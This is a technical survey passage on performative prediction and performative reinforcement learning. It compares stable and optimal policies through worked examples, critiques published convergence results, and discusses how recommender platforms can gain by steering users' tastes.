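The stable model now moves from round to round, so retraining has to track it. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − αₜ)εβ/m, where αₜ is the share of the change that comes from outside events. If εβ/m is 1.5, retraining may diverge when the model drives all the change, but the factor falls to 0.75 when half the change comes from outside. In that case, if outside events move the stable model by at most one unit per round, the retrained model eventually stays within about four units of it.

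Lee and Zrnic found both effects in simulations based on the credit records of 30,000 people. When the outside part jumped at random each round, retraining did better if its share shrank quickly. When the outside part stayed fixed, retraining did better if its share stayed large, because the constant data steadied the model. They measured performance against each round's stable model, which may itself be poor.

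Slow adaptation and outside drift can look alike in a site's records. In the habit example, rewards are still falling ten rounds after the last policy change, and an engineer could easily mistake this for a seasonal effect. Holding the policy fixed helps separate the two, because the change caused by the site should shrink by a fifth each round, while outside drift need not.

### Irreversible change

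The condition κ < 1 assumes that the influence of any past policy fades by at least a fixed factor each round, so no system can permanently change its users. With κ = 0.8, at most about 0.001 per cent of the original effect remains after 50 rounds. This assumption excludes cases such as a local newspaper that closes because a platform sent its readers elsewhere and does not reopen when the platform restores its old policy.

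The condition also rules out more than one long-run state for the same policy. Suppose that under one policy, viewers whose interest in a genre is above 1/2 move a fifth of the way toward 1 each round, and all others move a fifth of the way toward 0. Viewers who start at 0.51 approach 1, while those who start at 0.49 approach 0. The policy has no single performative value, and it may be stable for one audience and unstable for the other. Brown and colleagues concede that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed transition rule exists, let alone measure how sensitive it is.

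The no-regret approach needs none of these assumptions. Farina and Perdomo let the data in each round depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. They call a sequence of models stable if, as the number of rounds grows, no fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the sequence produced. Every no-regret algorithm produces such a sequence, even if the changes are irreversible. Mandal does not state this, but his bound on the local gap of a policy should extend in the same way, because it relies on the Hedge algorithm, which works for any sequence of environments.

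A stable sequence is less useful than a stable mixture. A site can keep drawing models from a stable mixture and getting the same kind of data if the environment has no memory. When it does have memory, the order of deployments matters, so a stable sequence describes past deployments but doesn't provide a model to deploy next. The definition also ignores any damage the sequence has done. For example, a news site's first model could permanently teach readers to click only on sensational headlines. If later models predicted those clicks perfectly, no fixed model would do noticeably better on the resulting data, so the sequence would count as stable.

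## How much worse than an optimal policy can a stable one be?

Once retraining has converged, no other model fits the current data better than the deployed one. How much worse the deployed model is than an optimal one depends on how other models would have changed the data. Perdomo and colleagues calculate this gap exactly for a biased coin, in an environment without memory.

### The biased coin

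A feature X is either +1 or −1. The learner chooses θ, and the model predicts that the probability of heads is 1/2 + θX. The coin actually comes up heads with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the feature's own influence on the coin and ε measures how strongly the prediction pushes the outcome in the predicted direction. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

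Write q = μ + εθ, so that the true probability of heads is 1/2 + qX. The expected loss has two parts: the coin's own variance, 1/4 − q², and the squared error in the predicted probability, (θ − q)². Together they give a performative risk of

1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

Three choices of θ are worth comparing.

- The *static* solution is θ = μ, which would be right if predictions had no effect.
- The stable solution is θ = μ/(1 − ε). When the data are fixed, the best prediction is the true probability, so θ must equal μ + εθ.
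- The optimal solution is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), where the derivative of the performative risk is zero.

With μ = ε = 0.2, the results are as follows. The case X = −1 is the mirror image of X = 1.

| Model | θ | Prediction at X = 1 | True probability at X = 1 | Loss from the coin's variance | Loss from wrong probabilities | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.1940 |
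| Stable | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

The stable model is *calibrated*, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. The optimal model predicts a 0.833 chance of heads when the true chance is 0.767. Overstating the chance pushes the coin further from 50–50 and makes the outcome easier to predict, which lowers the loss more than the miscalibration raises it. This is a small case of steering, because the loss falls through a change in the population rather than a better fit.

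A learner that retrains at the optimum responds only to the miscalibration. It moves to θ = 0.267 and forecasts a loss of 0.1789, but the coin becomes less predictable and the loss rises to 0.1860. Further retraining raises the loss to 0.1875.

If a prediction makes the predicted outcome less likely, the error goes in the opposite direction. With ε = −0.2, the stable solution is 0.167 and the optimal one is 0.143. The optimal model now understates the feature's influence, because a prediction further from 50–50 would move the coin's actual odds closer to 50–50.

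### Why stable and optimal models are often close

In the table, the optimal model's loss is only about 2 per cent lower than the stable model's. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two models must be close whenever the loss is strongly convex and the data respond only weakly to the model. Let D be the distance between the stable and optimal parameters, and let L be the maximum change in the loss per unit change in the data. The proof first compares the two models on the same data.

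1. On the stable model's data, the stable model is the best one. Strong convexity implies that the optimal model's loss there is higher by at least (m/2)D².
2. The optimal model's own data differ from these by at most εD, so its loss on them is lower by at most LεD.
3. Combining the two steps gives

stable loss − optimal loss ≤ LεD − (m/2)D².

The left side cannot be negative, so D is at most 2Lε/m, which is the published distance bound. The right side is at most L²ε²/(2m) for any D, so the inequality also limits the difference in loss directly. Perdomo and colleagues instead derive a looser limit from the distance bound, 2Lε(K + Lε)/m, where K is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the model.

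In the coin example, m = 2, and if predictions must lie between 0 and 1, L = 1 and K = 2. The distance bound is 0.2, compared with a true distance of 0.083. The direct limit on the difference in loss is 0.01, compared with a true difference of 0.004. The looser limit is 0.44, which is more than the loss of 0.25 from always predicting 1/2.

*Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (Zhao, 2022) shows that the distance bound holds without full strong convexity, as long as the loss on the stable model's data grows at least in proportion to the squared distance from the stable model. Even without this growth, the difference in loss is at most L times the largest possible shift in the data.

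Training cautiously does not remove the difference between a stable policy and an optimal one. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2026) proves bounds of the same kind for a learner that has few samples and therefore minimizes its loss on the worst distribution near its sample. Minimizing the worst-case loss protects against sampling error, but the set of possible distributions is still centered on data that the deployed model produced, and the method does not account for how a different model would move that center.

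### A stable model can be the worst one

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a problem in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of all. The data consist of a single point z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (m/2)θ². The performative risk is therefore

(m/2 − εβ)θ².

Each round of retraining multiplies θ by εβ/m, so retraining converges to θ = 0 whenever ε is below m/β. But once ε exceeds m/(2β), the coefficient in the formula is negative, and θ = 0 maximizes the loss instead of minimizing it. For any ε between m/(2β) and m/β, retraining therefore converges to the worst possible model. The difference in loss between this model and the optimal one can be arbitrarily large if the learner can choose from a wide enough range of θ.

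When μ = 0, the biased coin gives the same loss function apart from a constant, so the function is less artificial than it looks. Both m and β are then 2, so the critical values of ε are 1/2 and 1. Suppose ε = 0.9 and θ may lie between −0.5 and 0.5. When θ = 0.5 and X = 1, the model predicts heads with certainty, and heads comes up 95 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens if the learner starts at θ = 0.5 and retrains.

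| Round | θ | Loss forecast from the previous data | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | – | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.048 | 0.088 |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.086 | 0.119 |
| 3 | 0.365 | 0.117 | 0.144 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In each round the learner correctly calculates that the new model fits the latest data slightly better, but the loss still goes up. It ends up predicting 1/2 for a coin that has become fair, and its loss is five times what it was at the start.

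The bounds still hold here. The distance bound is 0.9, which is useless because no allowed model is more than 0.5 from the stable one. Miller and colleagues point out that L is often large enough to make this bound useless. The direct bound on the difference in loss is more accurate, at 0.2025 when the true difference is 0.2. But that is nearly the whole loss of the stable model, so the bound, though accurate, does not show that the stable model is close to optimal. Convergence depends on how much the data change the *slope* of the loss, which β measures. L, which measures how much the data change the loss itself, affects how much worse a stable model can be than an optimal one, but it does not appear in the condition for convergence.

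### Splitting the gap for policies

In performative reinforcement learning, Mandal and colleagues bound how far the policy found by penalized retraining falls short of the optimal performative value. For small sensitivities, their bound is proportional to

S^(5/3) A^(1/3) ε^(2/3) / (1 − γ)^(14/3),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and ε is the larger of the two sensitivities. The bound goes to zero as the environment stops responding. With ten states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, however, the expression is about 160,000, while no policy can earn more than 10. The result also relies on their theorem for full retraining, whose proof has a gap when transitions can change.

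A more informative approach is to ask where the shortfall comes from. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, prove what they call the performative performance difference lemma. Let π be the deployed policy and π* an optimal one, and let V(π′; π) again be the return from playing π′ in the environment that π has produced. The lemma starts by adding and subtracting the return of the optimal policy in the deployed policy's environment:

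V(π*; π*) − V(π; π) = [V(π*; π) − V(π; π)] + [V(π*; π*) − V(π*; π)].

In the first bracket, the policy changes and the environment stays fixed. This bracket is the same weighted sum of one-step gains, called *advantages*, that appears in the global gap, with π* as the rival policy. If π is stable, it is zero or negative.

The second bracket keeps the policy fixed and changes the environment. The lemma expresses it as

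1/(1 − γ) × the average of [change in r(s, a) + γ Σ (change in P(s′ | s, a)) × V*(s′)].

The average is over the states and actions that π* visits in the old environment, and V*(s′) is the value of state s′ under π* in the new one. A learner that retrains never estimates this part. In the one-state policy example, this part accounts for the entire gain of 0.025 per step, all through rewards.

Shifts in the transitions can matter far more. Suppose a video site shows each current viewer either a familiar item, which earns 1, or a new one, which earns 0.9 + 0.05θ, where θ is the share of new items in the site's policy. Viewers like variety, so they stay with probability 0.8 + 0.1θ, whichever item they have just seen. Those who leave never return. The discount factor is γ = 0.9.

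In every environment, familiar items earn more than new ones and retain viewers equally well. The only stable policy is therefore to show only familiar items, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or 3.57. The optimal policy is to show only new items, which is worth 0.95/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or 5.00. The lemma divides the difference as follows.

| Source of the difference | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
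| Advantage in the old environment | 3.571 × (0.9 − 1) | −0.357 |
| Shift of rewards | 3.571 × 0.05 | +0.179 |
| Shift of transitions | 3.571 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 | +1.607 |
| Total | | +1.429 |

The number 3.571 is the discounted time a viewer spends on the site in the old environment. The site's records cover only the first row, in which new items look like a mistake. Retraining reaches the stable policy in a single round from any starting point, but the site then earns 29 per cent less than it could have.

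### How large the ignored part can be

Because the first bracket is never positive for a stable policy, the shortfall is at most the second bracket. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let a be the largest difference in any reward between the stable policy's environment and the optimal policy's, and let τ be the largest difference in transition probabilities, added up over next states. The shortfall is then at most

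a/(1 − γ) + γτ/(2(1 − γ)²),

or 10a + 45τ when γ = 0.9. If both differences are 0.01, a stable policy gives up at most 0.55 out of a possible 10. In the video example they are 0.05 and 0.2, and the bound is 9.5, far above the true 1.43, because it allows for viewers who never leave.

If π is only approximately stable, its shortfall in its own environment adds to the bound. For a policy that is stable under the quadratic penalty, this adds at most 50λ. The same bound applies to a mixture with no global gap in Mandal's sense, but not to one that is only locally stable.

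Basu and colleagues derive a similar inequality from Lipschitz constants for the rewards and transitions. They conclude that any method that seeks stability falls short of the optimum by an amount of order 1/(1 − γ). The inequality doesn't support this, because it only limits how large the shortfall can be, and a stable policy may have none. Its transition term also grows as 1/(1 − γ)², not 1/(1 − γ).

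They also compared methods in a version of the grid world with one follower, running each for 1,000 rounds with 20 random seeds. Ordinary retraining from samples settled almost completely, with successive occupancy measures less than 10⁻¹⁴ apart, but its value stayed near 0. Mixed delayed retraining reached a value of about 5. Their own method, which also estimates the shift terms, reached about 18 while its policy kept changing. One would expect this ranking from the lemma. The values themselves are hard to interpret, because with γ = 0.9 even a reward of 1 at every step would add up to only 10.

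### When the two notions coincide

A stable model is also optimal if every alternative does worse on the present data by at least as much as it could gain by changing the data. In a simple case given by Zhao, the lowest achievable loss is the same on every data set a model could produce. A stable model attains that loss on the data it produces, so no other model can achieve a lower loss on the data that it produces itself. For policies, the corresponding condition is that the best achievable return is the same in every environment.

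Noise with constant variance is one way to satisfy this condition. Let the outcome be y = c + εθ plus such noise, and let the loss be (y − θ)². The stable and optimal models are then both c/(1 − ε), because no prediction can make the outcome less noisy. They still coincide when ε is above 1, although each round of retraining then moves further from that model. The biased coin fails the condition because its variance depends on the prediction.

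For smooth problems, the slope of the performative risk can also show that a stable model is not optimal. One part of the slope comes from how the model changes the loss on fixed data, and the other comes from how the model changes the data. At a stable model that is not at the edge of the allowed range, the first part is zero, so the model can be optimal only if the second part is zero too. In the coin example with μ = ε = 0.2, the second part is −0.1, so the stable model is not optimal. The second part plays the same role as the extra term in Kydland and Prescott's condition for an optimal plan.

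Chen and Huang make the corresponding point for policies. An optimal policy must be a stationary point of the performative value, meaning that no small change of policy raises the value to first order, but a stable policy need not be one. A stationary point is not necessarily optimal, however. In the counterexample by Miller and colleagues, both parts of the slope are zero at θ = 0, and the model there is the worst available.

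## Can a learner find the performatively optimal policy?

A learner can measure the performative value of any policy by deploying it and waiting for the environment to respond. But it cannot try every policy, and data from one environment do not determine how another policy would perform in the environment it creates. To find an optimal policy, the learner therefore has to assume something about how the environment responds to policies.

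Following the slope of the performative value is not always enough, because the value need not be concave and can have several peaks. The biased coin from the previous section shows this. If the feature's own influence is μ = 0.05 and the strength of the prediction's push is ε = 0.9, the performative risk of a model θ is

1/4 − 0.1θ − 0.8θ².

The loss is highest at θ = −0.0625 and falls on either side. If θ must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, a learner that starts at −0.1 and keeps taking small steps that lower the loss ends at −0.5, where the loss is 0.1. The loss is zero at θ = 0.5, but any small step from −0.5 toward 0.5 increases the loss.

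### Methods for predictors

Kehrenberg and colleagues divide the methods for finding optimal predictors into those that assume only general regularity in the response and those that model the response explicitly.

Izzo, Ying and Zou introduced *performative gradient descent* in 2021. It compares data from recent deployments to estimate the part of the slope that comes from the change in the data, a part that ordinary training ignores. In the coin example with μ = ε = 0.2, the slope at the stable model is −0.1. With a step size of 0.5, the learner moves from 0.25 to 0.30, then to 0.32, and approaches the optimum at 0.333.

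As Chen and Huang point out, this method is proven to converge only to a stationary point, where no small change to the policy gives a first-order improvement. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic found conditions under which the performative risk is convex, so that a stationary point is optimal. The loss must be strongly convex enough to outweigh the data's response to the model (m > 2εβ), and the data produced by an average of two models must be, roughly, no harder to predict than a mixture of the data from each. The coin example meets the first condition only if ε is below 1/2.

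Miller and colleagues also proposed a two-stage method, in which the learner deploys several models, fits a formula for the response, and then calculates the optimum. With the coin, a learner that deployed θ = 0.2 and then θ = 0.3 would find that the feature's influence on the outcome is 0.24 and then 0.26. A straight line through these two points gives μ = ε = 0.2, from which the learner can calculate the optimum without further trials. But the method can fail if the formula is wrong. The school, for example, helps every pupil whose predicted risk of dropping out exceeds 1/2. If it deploys predictions of 0.6 and 0.8, every pupil stays both times, so a straight line implies that predictions have no effect. The school then predicts 0 and helps no one, and every pupil drops out.

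According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, methods that use only measured losses are less sensitive to such errors but converge slowly. Fitting a model of the response can be faster even when the model is partly wrong.

A third method treats the search as a *bandit problem*, named after a gambler who learns what a slot machine pays only by playing it. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner showed in 2022 that a learner who knows the sensitivity ε can learn more from each deployment, because data from one model also provide information about similar models. The learner first computes another model's loss on the current data. If that model were deployed, its loss on the resulting data would differ from this estimate by at most Lε times the distance between the two models, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data.

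In the coin example with μ = ε = 0.2, L is 1 and the stable model has a loss of 0.1875. On the same data, a model at distance x has a loss of 0.1875 + x². Deploying that model changes the data, which can lower its loss by at most 0.2x. No model more than 0.2 away can therefore be better, so deploying the stable model rules out everything below 0.05 or above 0.45. If the learner then deploys 0.35, which has a loss of 0.1835, the optimum must lie between 0.073 and 0.227 or between 0.273 and 0.390. The two deployments together eliminate 73 per cent of the original range, including the stable model.

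This reasoning works less well for policies, because a small change in transitions can have a large effect on the return. In the previous section's video example, a site that shows only familiar items calculates that showing only new ones would reduce its return by 0.36. But the general bound allows the change in the environment to add as much as 9.5, so the site cannot rule out showing new items. Showing new items is optimal in this example, but the bound would be just as loose for a bad policy that changed the environment by the same amount.

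### Deploying slightly different policies

Chen and Huang's *zeroth-order Frank–Wolfe* algorithm was the first method for performative reinforcement learning proven to converge to an optimal policy. "Zeroth-order" means the learner measures values and needs no formula for their slope. Each iteration has four steps.

1. Pick a random direction u of length 1 whose entries add up to zero in each state, so that moving the policy π along it leaves the total probability at 1.
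2. Deploy π + hu and π − hu for some small h, and measure the performative value of each.
3. Do this for N directions and estimate the slope as S(A − 1)/(2hN) × Σ [V(π + hu) − V(π − hu)] u, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and V(π) is short for V(π; π).
4. In each state, find the action with the highest estimated slope, and move π a small fraction of the way toward a policy that nearly always plays it.

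In the one-state example from the first section, a policy plays action a with probability θ and earns 1/2 + 0.2θ − 0.4θ² per step. To estimate the slope at θ = 0.1, the site could deploy θ = 0.15 and θ = 0.05, which earn 0.521 and 0.509. The estimate is 0.012/0.1 = 0.12, so the site raises θ toward the optimum at 1/4. A site that instead retrains at θ = 0.1 sees a reward of 0.48 for a and 0.52 for b, so it stops playing a.

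Chen and Huang use *entropy regularisation* to rule out misleading stationary points. They add λ times the entropy of the policy's choice to the reward at each step. Entropy measures how random the choice is, from zero if the policy always plays the same action to ln A if all A actions are equally likely. The slope of this bonus grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, which would disrupt the estimates. But Chen and Huang prove that every stationary policy plays each action with at least some minimum probability, so the search can avoid probabilities near zero.

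Their main result is a property called *gradient dominance*. Let G(π) be the largest first-order gain from moving π toward any other policy, and let d_min be the lowest frequency with which any policy visits any state. Then for an optimal policy π*,

V(π*) − V(π) ≤ G(π)/d_min − (c/2) ‖π* − π‖²,

where V now includes the entropy bonus. At a stationary policy G is zero, so if c is not negative, the policy is optimal. The constant c is d_min λ/(1 − γ) minus terms that grow with the sensitivity of the rewards and transitions and with how quickly that sensitivity itself changes. Chen and Huang describe the condition c ≥ 0 as the regulariser dominating the environmental shift.

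### How much regularisation the guarantee needs

If only the rewards respond, and they respond linearly, the condition becomes

λ ≥ 4ε_r √A / (d_min³ (1 − γ)).

The one-state example has ε_r = 0.2, A = 2 and d_min = 1, so with γ = 0.9 the theorem requires λ to be at least 11.3. With a bonus that large, the best policy is θ = 0.496, which earns 0.501 per step before the bonus. The stable policy earns 0.500 and the true optimum earns 0.525, so the policy that the theorem guarantees achieves almost none of the possible gain over the stable policy. With λ = 0.01, the best policy is θ = 0.263, which earns 0.5249. The algorithm should find this policy because the value in this example is concave for any λ, but the theorem does not cover a λ that small.

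The minimum λ grows quickly with the number of states S, since d_min is at most 1/S. With ten states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε_r = 0.01, λ must be at least 800. The bonus can then reach 1,109 per step, while rewards are at most 1. In general, maximizing the value with the bonus can reduce the actual reward by up to λ ln A/(1 − γ), so with four actions this bound is informative only for λ below 0.72.

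When transitions respond too, raising λ may not help, because one of the subtracted terms also grows with λ. In the ten-state case, no λ satisfies the condition unless the transition sensitivity is below about 0.0000007. In their abstract, Chen and Huang claim convergence to "the desired" optimal policy, but that policy is optimal with the bonus included, and the proof applies only to environments that barely respond or to bonuses much larger than the rewards.

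The number of policy evaluations grows roughly as 1/δ⁴, where δ is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many evaluations. This growth is polynomial, as Chen and Huang say, but each evaluation must also be accurate to within about δ². A site that estimates values by averaging over users would need about 1/δ⁴ users per evaluation, or about 1/δ⁸ users in total.

### The experiment with five states

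Chen and Huang compared their algorithm with retraining in a simulation with five states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and λ = 0.5. The reward for an action is the probability that the deployed policy chooses it, and the transitions also depend on the policy. Both methods started from the uniform policy. Retraining stayed there because that policy is stable, while their algorithm improved on it over 401 iterations.

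The paper plots curves but doesn't report scores. The environment is simple enough that the values can be calculated by hand. The optimal policy plays one action about 92 per cent of the time in each state. Its value is 20.6 with the bonus and 17.1 without it, compared with 18.9 and 5.0 for the uniform policy.

The experiment does not test the theorem, because with these settings the positive part of c is at most 2 and the response of the rewards alone subtracts at least 80,000. Gradient dominance does fail here, since the uniform policy is stable and also a stationary point of the performative value. A learner whose steps were proportional to the exact slope would have been stuck there too. The Frank–Wolfe method escapes because its step length does not depend on the size of the slope, so even a tiny difference between two measurements moves the policy 1 per cent of the way toward a single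 action in each state.

Retraining also performs poorly here only because of the bonus. Without it, a learner that breaks any ties would respond to any environment by playing a single action in each state. Deploying that policy raises the reward for those actions to 1, which gives a value of 20, the highest possible. One round of retraining would therefore have found an optimal policy.

### The three terms of the performative gradient

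The *Performative Policy Gradient* algorithm of Basu and colleagues uses a formula for the slope instead of measuring it with pairs of deployments. Let θ now stand for all the parameters of the policy, and ∇ for the slope with respect to them. The gradient of the performative value is the expected sum over time of γᵗ times

Adv(s, a) ∇log π(a | s) + ∇r(s, a) + γV(s′) ∇log P(s′ | s, a).

The first term is the usual policy gradient. Adv(s, a) is the advantage of action a, the amount by which it beats the policy's average in state s, so this term favors actions that do well in the present environment. Basu and colleagues obtained the other two terms by differentiating the rewards and transitions along with the policy. The second term is the change in the rewards. The third is the change in the transitions, and it favors policies that make valuable next states s′ more likely.

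Their printed formula has Adv(s, a) in the third term where V(s′) should be. Taken literally, this would remove the effect of the transitions, because the next-state probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes cancel when multiplied by something that does not depend on the next state. The corresponding formula in Chen and Huang's appendix does contain the value of the next state. The error does not affect the algorithm, which replaces the advantage with an estimate based on sampled returns, and these depend on the user's next state.

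In the video example, new items earn less than familiar ones, but variety keeps viewers on the site. This example shows how much each term can matter. The slope of the value with respect to the share of new items is as follows.

| Share of new items | Usual term | Reward shift | Transition shift | Total slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.36 | 0 | +1.15 | +0.79 |
| 0.5 | −0.32 | +0.11 | +1.57 | +1.36 |
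| 1 | −0.26 | +0.26 | +2.37 | +2.37 |

A learner that uses only the first term reduces the share of new items to 0, the stable policy, while a learner that uses all three terms raises it to 1, the optimal policy.

Here the response is known, but in practice the learner lacks ∇r and ∇log P, and trajectories collected under one policy do not reveal them. Basu and colleagues work out the case of a family of environments in which the response has a known form. Each action's reward is proportional to its own policy parameter, up to a limit, and the transition probabilities are exponential functions of the parameters. This choice is awkward because adding the same constant to all the parameters of a state changes the rewards but not the policy, so the learner could get more reward without changing anything that users see.

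### What Basu and colleagues prove

The abstract describes the algorithm's goal as "policies that remain optimal under the distribution shifts induced by themselves", which is the definition of a stable policy. In the one-state example, the performatively optimal policy, θ = 1/4, does not remain optimal under its own shift, while θ = 0 does. The body of the paper correctly defines the optimal policy as the one with the highest performative value, and the algorithm is designed to maximize that value. The abstract's wording is unchanged in the February 2026 revision and also appears on the paper's ICML 2026 page.

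The first version, from December 2025, proved convergence to within δ + 1/(1 − γ) of the optimum. More iterations can reduce δ but not the second term. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the second term is as large as the range of possible values, so every policy satisfies the guarantee. The revised version keeps this result, up to a constant factor, for the special family of environments. Even there, the proof requires that the transitions respond less and less as γ approaches 1.

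The revision also covers environments that respond smoothly in general, with a remaining error of order C/(1 − γ)². C is a coverage factor, the largest ratio between how often an optimal policy and the learner's policy visit any pair of state and action, and it is never below 1. The proof gives the constants. For rewards of at most 1, the remaining error is

√2 (1 + C)(L_r + L_P)/(1 − γ)²,

where L_r and L_P limit how much the rewards and transitions can change in total. With both at 0.01, γ = 0.9 and the best possible coverage, this is 5.7 out of a possible 10. By the bound in the previous section, any stable policy in the same environment falls short by at most 0.55. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the new algorithm to retraining that has reached a stable policy. The cause lies in the proof, which treats both shift terms as errors of the largest possible size and so makes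 no use of the information they add.

Basu and colleagues suggest that some irreducible error may be inherent in performative reinforcement learning. It is not inherent in every case, because Chen and Huang's theorem has no such error when its condition holds. Basu and colleagues' revised paper also states that no algorithm with provable convergence to an optimal policy existed, although Chen and Huang had published one in 2025.

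### Scores in the grid world

The experimental results look better than the theory. In the grid-world comparison from the previous section, Performative Policy Gradient reached a value of about 18, while ordinary retraining stayed near 0. A version with an entropy bonus reached about 11, and mixed delayed retraining did not improve notably. Performative Policy Gradient took 11.7 seconds of computing time per round, compared with 13.0 for ordinary retraining and 24.3 for mixed delayed retraining.

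However, the scores do not fit the stated rewards. The appendix lists only penalties: 0.01 for a blank cell, 0.02 for a goal cell, 0.5 for a hazard and 0.05 for an intervention. No policy could therefore have a positive return. Even if the program counted every penalty as a gain, a policy could collect at most 0.55 per step, or 5.5 in total with γ = 0.9. A score of 18 must come from another scale or an error, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

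The comparison also favored the new method in some ways. The researchers tried several learning rates and entropy weights for their own algorithm, but for the two retraining methods they used the penalty from earlier work. The follower responded at once, while the mixed method was designed for environments that change gradually. In describing the experiment, the researchers do not explain how their algorithm obtained the gradients of the follower's response, and obtaining them is the hardest part of applying the algorithm to people. Neither paper compares its algorithm with the other's.

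### When every trial changes people

Evaluating a policy takes a little computing time in a simulation, but on a real platform it means deploying the policy and letting users respond to it. Chen and Huang's experiment, on a problem with five states, evaluated two policies for each of 1,000 directions in each of 401 iterations. That is 802,000 evaluations, which would take about 2,200 years at one deployment a day.

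A platform could run many trials at once by giving different policies to different groups of users. This works only if each group responds to its own policy alone. If video makers adapt their videos to the average policy across the site, every group sees the same new videos, and comparing groups does not measure the effect of that change.

Testing smaller policy changes disturbs users less but requires far more data. In the one-state example, suppose the reward is a click, and the site wants the sampling error to be at most half the difference it is trying to measure. To compare θ = 0.15 with θ = 0.05, it needs about 14,000 recommendations under each policy. To compare 0.1001 with 0.0999, it needs about 3.5 billion under each. Larger differences between the two policies require less data but can bias the estimate of the slope when the response is curved.

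Slow adaptation can give the estimated slope the wrong sign. Suppose viewers' habits move only a fifth of the way toward the current policy each round, and two similar groups start with habits formed at θ = 0.1. The site shows one group θ = 0.15 and the other θ = 0.05. After one round, the estimated slope is −0.008, so the site would lower θ. The estimate is 0.068 after five rounds and 0.103 after ten, while the true long-run slope is 0.12. Each trial therefore has to last long enough for its participants to form new habits.

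Trying bad policies also lowers the site's reward. If the site tried eleven evenly spaced values of θ from 0 to 1, each for the same length of time after viewers had adjusted, it would earn 0.46 per step on average. The stable policy earns 0.50 and the optimal one 0.525, so the site would have to run the optimal policy for 1.6 times as long as the search to make up the reward it lost by not running the stable policy. This counts only the site's reward, not what viewers lost under the worse policies.

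Finding a stable solution usually takes less experimentation. Farina and Perdomo describe methods for finding optimal predictors as "relatively scarce", whereas their own method for stable mixtures needs about d log(1/δ) deployments for d parameters. For 30 parameters and δ = 0.01, that is about 140 deployments, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A policy with ten states and four actions also has 30 free probabilities, but at the same δ, Chen and Huang's 1/δ⁴ is 100 million before constants. The problems differ because Farina and Perdomo's result is for predictors with a convex loss, but the contrast explains why a platform might settle for stability even if it would prefer the optimum.

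All of these methods also assume that a trial has no lasting effect on users. If a site deploys π + hu first and some viewers leave permanently, it then measures π − hu on only the viewers who remain. The difference between the two values therefore depends on the order of the trials, and the site cannot repeat them in the other order on the same people.

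## Why can an optimal policy gain by making users easier to satisfy?

Suppose a platform overcomes these obstacles and finds its performatively optimal policy. Part of that policy's value may come from suiting users as they were, and part from changing them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first part *learning* and the second *steering*. For a platform that now uses policy π and is considering π′, the split is

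V(π′; π′) = V(π′; π) + [V(π′; π′) − V(π′; π)].

The first term on the right is the return from playing π′ with today's users. The bracketed term is the steering part. It captures the effect of the changed environment, which the lemma by Basu and colleagues also isolates. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the loss in the same way, with steering meaning that the population is moved to where the loss is low. A platform that measures only its total return cannot distinguish the two parts.

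### Narrow content and narrow tastes

Consider a site that shows narrow content, such as endless videos on one theme, with probability θ and varied content otherwise. Each user has either a narrow taste or a varied one. Narrow content earns 1 from a user with a narrow taste, varied content earns 0.6 from a user with a varied taste, and a mismatch earns nothing. The share of users with a narrow taste depends on what the site shows:

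x = 0.2 + 0.6θ.

On average, narrow content therefore pays x and varied content pays 0.6(1 − x). The performative value per recommendation is

θx + (1 − θ) × 0.6(1 − x) = 0.48 − 0.64θ + 0.96θ².

The site earns the most, 0.80, at θ = 1, where it shows only narrow content. It earns 0.48 when it shows only varied content. The table gives the earnings of each policy with each population.

| Policy | Users shaped by varied content (x = 0.2) | Users shaped by narrow content (x = 0.8) |
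|---|---|---|
| Only varied content | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Only narrow content | 0.20 | 0.80 |

By the tastes that users have at θ = 0, switching to narrow content is a mistake that lowers earnings from 0.48 to 0.20. The change in tastes then adds 0.60, so the whole gain of 0.32 comes from steering. (Both policies are stable, so retraining would not move the site from one to the other.)

The optimal policy and the old one match content to tastes equally well, since 80 per cent of users see content that suits them under each. The optimal policy earns more because a satisfied user with a narrow taste is worth 1 to the site, while one with a varied taste is worth only 0.6. If nobody's taste moves the other way, 60 per cent of users go from a varied taste to a narrow one. The 20 per cent who already had a narrow taste are better served than before, but the 20 per cent who still want variety no longer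 get any.

Better personalization would help that last group, but the site would still have an incentive to narrow users' tastes. If it always showed each user suitable content, it would earn 0.6 + 0.4x, which is 0.4 more for every user whose taste it narrowed.

How much a platform can gain this way depends on how far it can move its users. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review a measure of this called *performative power*, the largest average change in users' data that any action open to the firm could cause. If a change of taste counts as a distance of 1, the site at θ = 0 has a performative power of 0.6. Each changed taste can add at most 1 to its earnings, so steering can add at most 0.6, and the narrow policy adds exactly that. A firm with no performative power can only learn its users' tastes, much as a small firm in a competitive market has to accept the going price.

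In a simple economic model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, personalization increases performative power, while competition between two firms with interchangeable services eliminates it. But people in that model change their data deliberately and know what they give up by doing so. Competition may protect users less when their tastes change through habit, because users who do not notice the change have no reason to leave.

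### Estimating and penalizing preference shifts

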